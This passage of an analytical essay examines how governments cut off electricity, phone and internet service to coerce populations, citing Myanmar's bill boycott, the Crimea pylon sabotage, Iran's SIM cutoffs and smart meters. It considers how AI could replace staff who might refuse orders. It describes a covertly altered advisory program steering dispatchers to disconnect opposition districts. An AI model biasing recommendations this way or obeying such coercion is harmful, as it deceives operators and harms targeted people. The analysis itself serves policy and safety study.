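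Mitchell's argument about pipelines seems to apply to AI too. If software did the work of dispatchers and engineers, they could no longer threaten to stop work the way Northern Ireland's power workers did in 1974. On Mitchell's view, the public would then lose some political influence, even if no government ever used the software to cut anyone off.

### Making people pay

Customers in Myanmar supported the strike by refusing to pay their bills. The National Unity Government, which opposes the military, claimed that 98% of customers in the Yangon region and 97% in the Mandalay region were refusing. It put the military's losses at about 2 trillion kyats ($1 billion) in seven months, according to Radio Free Asia's *Electricity Bill Boycott Denies Myanmar Military US $1 Billion in Power Revenues*. A group of independent economists estimated about 100 billion kyats a month, or roughly a third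 as much over the same period. Even the lower figure is a large loss for a government that owed fixed payments to private power companies.

At first the military could do little about it. A dismissed electricity worker told Frontier Myanmar in 2021 that the ministry did not have enough people to disconnect many homes at once. In April 2022 the military ordered officials to step up collection, and crews in Yangon began disconnecting homes one by one.

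Frontier Myanmar's *Electricity boycott buckles in Yangon but powers on in the Dry Zone* describes a retired teacher whose house lost power that October. She thought the whole neighbourhood was dark, then found that only her home was. She gave in and paid her bill of about 2 million kyats. By then very few people in Yangon were still refusing to pay. Disconnecting homes individually worked, as the condition for yielding suggests it should.

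It also took soldiers. Frontier Myanmar's *All I want is a shower* reports that soldiers went with electricity staff on home visits and guarded electricity offices, which had become targets for bombs. In parts of the Sagaing and Magway regions, where armed resistance was strong, staff did not dare collect bills and many people kept refusing to pay. The military had the same legal power to disconnect people there as in Yangon, but it could not safely send anyone to do it.

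### The power lines to Crimea

By November 2015, Ukraine had closed Crimea's canal but still supplied 70–80% of the peninsula's electricity. On two nights that month, saboteurs blew up pylons on all four transmission lines from the mainland. OSW's *Crimea is left without power* (2015) reports that nobody claimed responsibility. A small team could have carried out the attacks, although two attempts in October had failed.

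Keeping the lines down took many more people. Activists had been blocking goods traffic into Crimea since September, and now announced they would block repairs until Russia released political prisoners there. They also wanted Russia to admit Ukrainian media and let exiled leaders of the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority, return home, according to *Crimea Struggles With Ukraine’s New Energy “War”* (Sambros, 2015). *Pro-Ukraine activists block repair of sabotaged power lines to Crimea* (Reuters, 2015) reports that Tatars and members of nationalist battalions stopped engineers from fixing the pylons.

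The Ukrainian government sent about 100 security personnel. Sambros considers this obviously too few and takes it as a sign that the government did not want a confrontation. A journalist quoted in The Interpreter's *Ukraine Live Day 643* described 70 National Guardsmen with machine guns storming the protesters' position. The authorities got an agreement to let repair crews through, but then the second explosion cut more of the supply.

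Repairs to one line began on 24 November, after President Petro Poroshenko met Tatar leaders. Ukrenergo then agreed with the activists to repair that line without switching it on, according to The Moscow Times' *One Sabotaged Crimean Power Line Will Be Repaired, But Not Connected* (2015). On 6 December members of Right Sector, a far-right paramilitary group, stopped crews from restarting it, according to Kozlowska's *Activists Block Crimea Power Line Relaunch* (2015). Some power began to flow two days later.

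The activists were able to keep people beside the pylons for more than two weeks only because their own government was reluctant to remove them. They did not get what they wanted. In early December Russia opened the first of several undersea cables to Crimea, and the following April it banned the Tatars' representative body. Sambros found that residents mostly blamed the Tatar leaders for the blackout.

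### Meters and access rules

Utilities can disconnect a household without a visit if its smart meter has a remote switch. American utilities had about 119 million smart meters by 2022, and many of them have this switch. In Britain, energy suppliers used warrants in 2022 to fit prepayment meters in more than 94,000 homes without the occupants' consent. If a home already had a smart meter, the supplier could switch it to prepayment from an office.

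Suppose a government wants to disconnect 500,000 homes, and a crew of two can disconnect 20 a day. With ordinary meters, 250 crews, or 500 people, would need 100 days, and they might need soldiers to protect them. With remote switches, a few clerks could do it in an afternoon. If one home in ten then bypasses its meter, 25 crews could visit those homes in 100 days, which is a tenth of the original fieldwork. The remaining visits would be to the people most determined to resist, and some of them will reconnect themselves after the crew leaves.

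Bypassing meters is common where people are poor or angry with the supplier. South Africa's prepaid meters needed a new code by November 2024, and the state power company, Eskom, found that well over a million of its customers had been buying no electricity through their meters. It suspected many of bypassing the meters or buying from illegal sellers. Software can often spot a likely bypass by comparing the power entering a street with the total on its meters, but someone has to go there to remove it.

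Authorities in Myanmar are also changing meters. In August 2026, Frontier Myanmar reported that smart meters were being tested and distributed in the capital. In November it reported that the MNDAA, an armed group that holds territory in the north-east, had ordered households in two areas to switch to prepaid meters, which cut off the supply when the credit runs out. An armed group with few clerks could use such meters to make people pay without sending anyone to their homes.

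Phone companies can also cut off a single SIM card. In *Iranians Say SIM Card Cutoffs Have Become A Tool To Punish Critics*, Ghazi describes how Iran uses this against activists, with effects well beyond losing phone service. The state doesn't have to locate the critic first, and the neighbours' phones keep working.

An access rule, such as Iran's whitelist, can cover a whole country at once, but it still takes staff to run. Iranian businesses had to prove their identity in person to get access. On 25 and 26 January 2026, traffic returned and disappeared several times in a day, which Filter Watch interprets as officials adjusting the filters as they went along. AI could probably do much of this work by checking applications and detecting which blocked services were disrupting banks or ministries.

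Before the coup in Myanmar, officials ordered phone companies to install software that would let the army listen to calls without the companies' help, Reuters reports. Some companies had not fully installed it by May 2021. A similar system for disconnecting customers would let a government bypass the chief executive and the technicians.

### Advice and authority to switch

Most of the new AI in electricity control rooms gives advice, and people still decide which lines to switch off. In July 2025 California's grid operator, CAISO, announced a trial of a program called Genie, which reads reports of equipment outages and picks out what matters to the operators. In January 2026 MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, announced it would work with Microsoft on AI for planning and for predicting weather disruption.

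Water companies have given software more control. At a treatment plant in Hwaseong, the South Korean state company K-water uses AI to set chemical doses and run pumps while staff supervise. For years, Dutch waterworks have used programs that forecast demand and adjust the flow automatically.

Much simpler equipment can already cut people off without an operator's approval, such as the relays that disconnect customers when a grid's frequency drops. In Chattanooga, Tennessee, about 1,200 automatic switches isolate damaged stretches of line and reroute power around them. Engineers set the rules for these devices in advance, so a government that wanted to use them against a particular district would need someone to change the rules.

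In December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the American agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means industrial control systems and similar equipment. According to this advice, utilities typically use predictive models close to the machinery, for example to detect a failing pump, and use large language models mainly on office networks.

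The agencies distinguish passive AI, which makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences the equipment. With active AI, a problem can get worse before the operators know about it. The agencies advise utilities to limit active control without a person involved, and to make sure they can go back to ordinary automation or manual operation. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The advice is voluntary, and it covers accidents and hackers but not misuse of the system by a utility's owner or government.

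A program that only gives advice can, in practice, end up making the decision. Suppose it alerts a dispatcher that the grid's frequency is falling and recommends disconnecting one of three districts. The dispatcher has a minute to decide and will probably follow the recommendation. Someone who had secretly altered the program could make it usually choose the opposition's district, and the dispatcher would carry out a punishment while believing it was an emergency measure. An engineer might later notice the pattern in the records, if the utility had kept them and the engineer could understand how the program made its choices.

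CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually. This would make it harder for them to recover from a fault or to undo a cut-off they considered illegal.

Replacing employees with AI can give the AI's supplier a veto. Some industrial equipment has built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, and CISA advises utilities to ask whether a product can operate without constant access to the vendor's cloud. A government that replaced its dispatchers with a foreign company's AI might no longer have to fear a strike, but the company could stop the service, or its own government could order it to do so. Running an open-weight model on local computers would avoid this problem.

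### Control rooms and field crews

A grid's control room needs very few people. In spring 2020 the New York Independent System Operator, which balances supply and demand for a state of about 20 million people, had 37 operators and support staff live at its two control centres so that Covid-19 would not leave it short of operators. The Mandalay township office described above employed 97 people, largely because its staff read meters and took payments in person.

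The 37 people who lived in the control centres of New York's system operator did not include repair crews, because the operator owns no power lines. Utilities employ those crews, and borrow thousands more workers after a disaster. In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl cut power to more than 2 million customers of CenterPoint, which distributes electricity in the Houston area. CenterPoint took more than a week to restore service, using around 15,000 workers, many of them from other states. That is about 400 times the number who lived in New York's control centres. The two figures come from different organisations, and hurricanes are rare, but a population that keeps sabotaging lines might cause repair work on a similar scale.

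Software could take over a different share of the work in each task:

| Task | What software could do | What would still need people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering and switching | Open breakers, disconnect meters, block SIM cards | Operating equipment with no remote control |
| Running what must stay on | Balance supply and demand, decide who is on a whitelist | Repairing lines, refuelling generators |
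| Holding the cut-off | Detect bypassed meters, watch cameras | Removing bypasses, guarding substations, searching for satellite terminals |
| Enforcing the demand | Check payments, reconnect those who comply | Making arrests, dispersing crowds |

Machines are starting to do some of the physical work too. Utilities inspect lines with drones, and in China some crews use robots to work on live wires. People still have to bring the robots to the site and deal with whatever the robots cannot handle.

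### What loyal AI would change

Replacing the 37 people in New York would barely reduce the number of workers a grid needs, but it would remove most of the people in the control centres who could refuse an improper order. An AI system loyal to a ruler would not go on strike, worry about relatives in the district it was disconnecting, or tell a journalist what it had done. It would also give the ruler the technical skills that soldiers lacked in Myanmar's data centres and Northern Ireland's power stations.

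An AI system could also have instructions to refuse such orders, but the protection would depend on who could change those instructions. A ruler who controlled the company running the system could have it retrained or replaced, much as Irancell's owners replaced Rafiei, and could then copy the version that complied to every utility in the country.

But staff are only one obstacle to maintaining a cut-off. When Thailand cut its electricity supply to Myawaddy, a border town in Myanmar, to try to close online scam centres there, residents bought solar panels. A rescue worker quoted in The Star's *War-torn Myanmar embraces solar to tackle power crisis* (2025) estimated that three out of four people now relied on them. Filter Watch describes volunteers in Iran who shared Starlink connections with thousands of others during the January shutdown. To stop this, a sender has to find and remove the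 panels and terminals.

Field engineers could also undo a cut-off by hand. The manual controls that Ukrainian staff used against hackers work just as well against the grid's owner. To prevent this, the owner would have to lock engineers out of the substations and post guards at hundreds of normally unstaffed sites. The owner could use cameras and AI to direct a small patrol, but one patrol couldn't cover several sites at once.

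Resistance can also damage the services that a ruler needs. In August 2021, armed groups in eastern Myanmar destroyed two pylons on a line from a hydroelectric plant because they believed the military was its main user. Repairs can take a long time when the area is unsafe. In Natogyi, a township in central Myanmar, sabotage and fighting that began in August 2024 left nearly 28,000 customers without electricity. Eleven Myanmar's *Electricity partially restored in Natogyi Township after year-long outage* (2025) reports that engineers and 38 technicians repaired the damage in late 2025, after security arrangements allowed them to work there.

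How much AI reduces the numbers therefore depends on how long the sender wants the cut-off to last and how people respond. A government with remote switches and software that carries out its orders might need only a few people to black out a district for a night. To keep the district dark for months, it has to deal with bypasses, generators, solar panels and sabotage, and it needs more people as the public gets better at resisting. A few patrols might be enough in a frightened or indifferent city, but in the parts of Sagaing where there was fighting, electricity staff did not even dare to collect bills.

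The guards and patrols can refuse orders too. If AI ran the control room, soldiers and police would decide whether to obey, rather than engineers. They are more used to taking orders and often have more to lose if the government falls. Armed robots could eventually replace some of them, as Davidson and his co-authors fear. The ruler would then have ground forces that cannot refuse, and could coerce people without cutting off any services.
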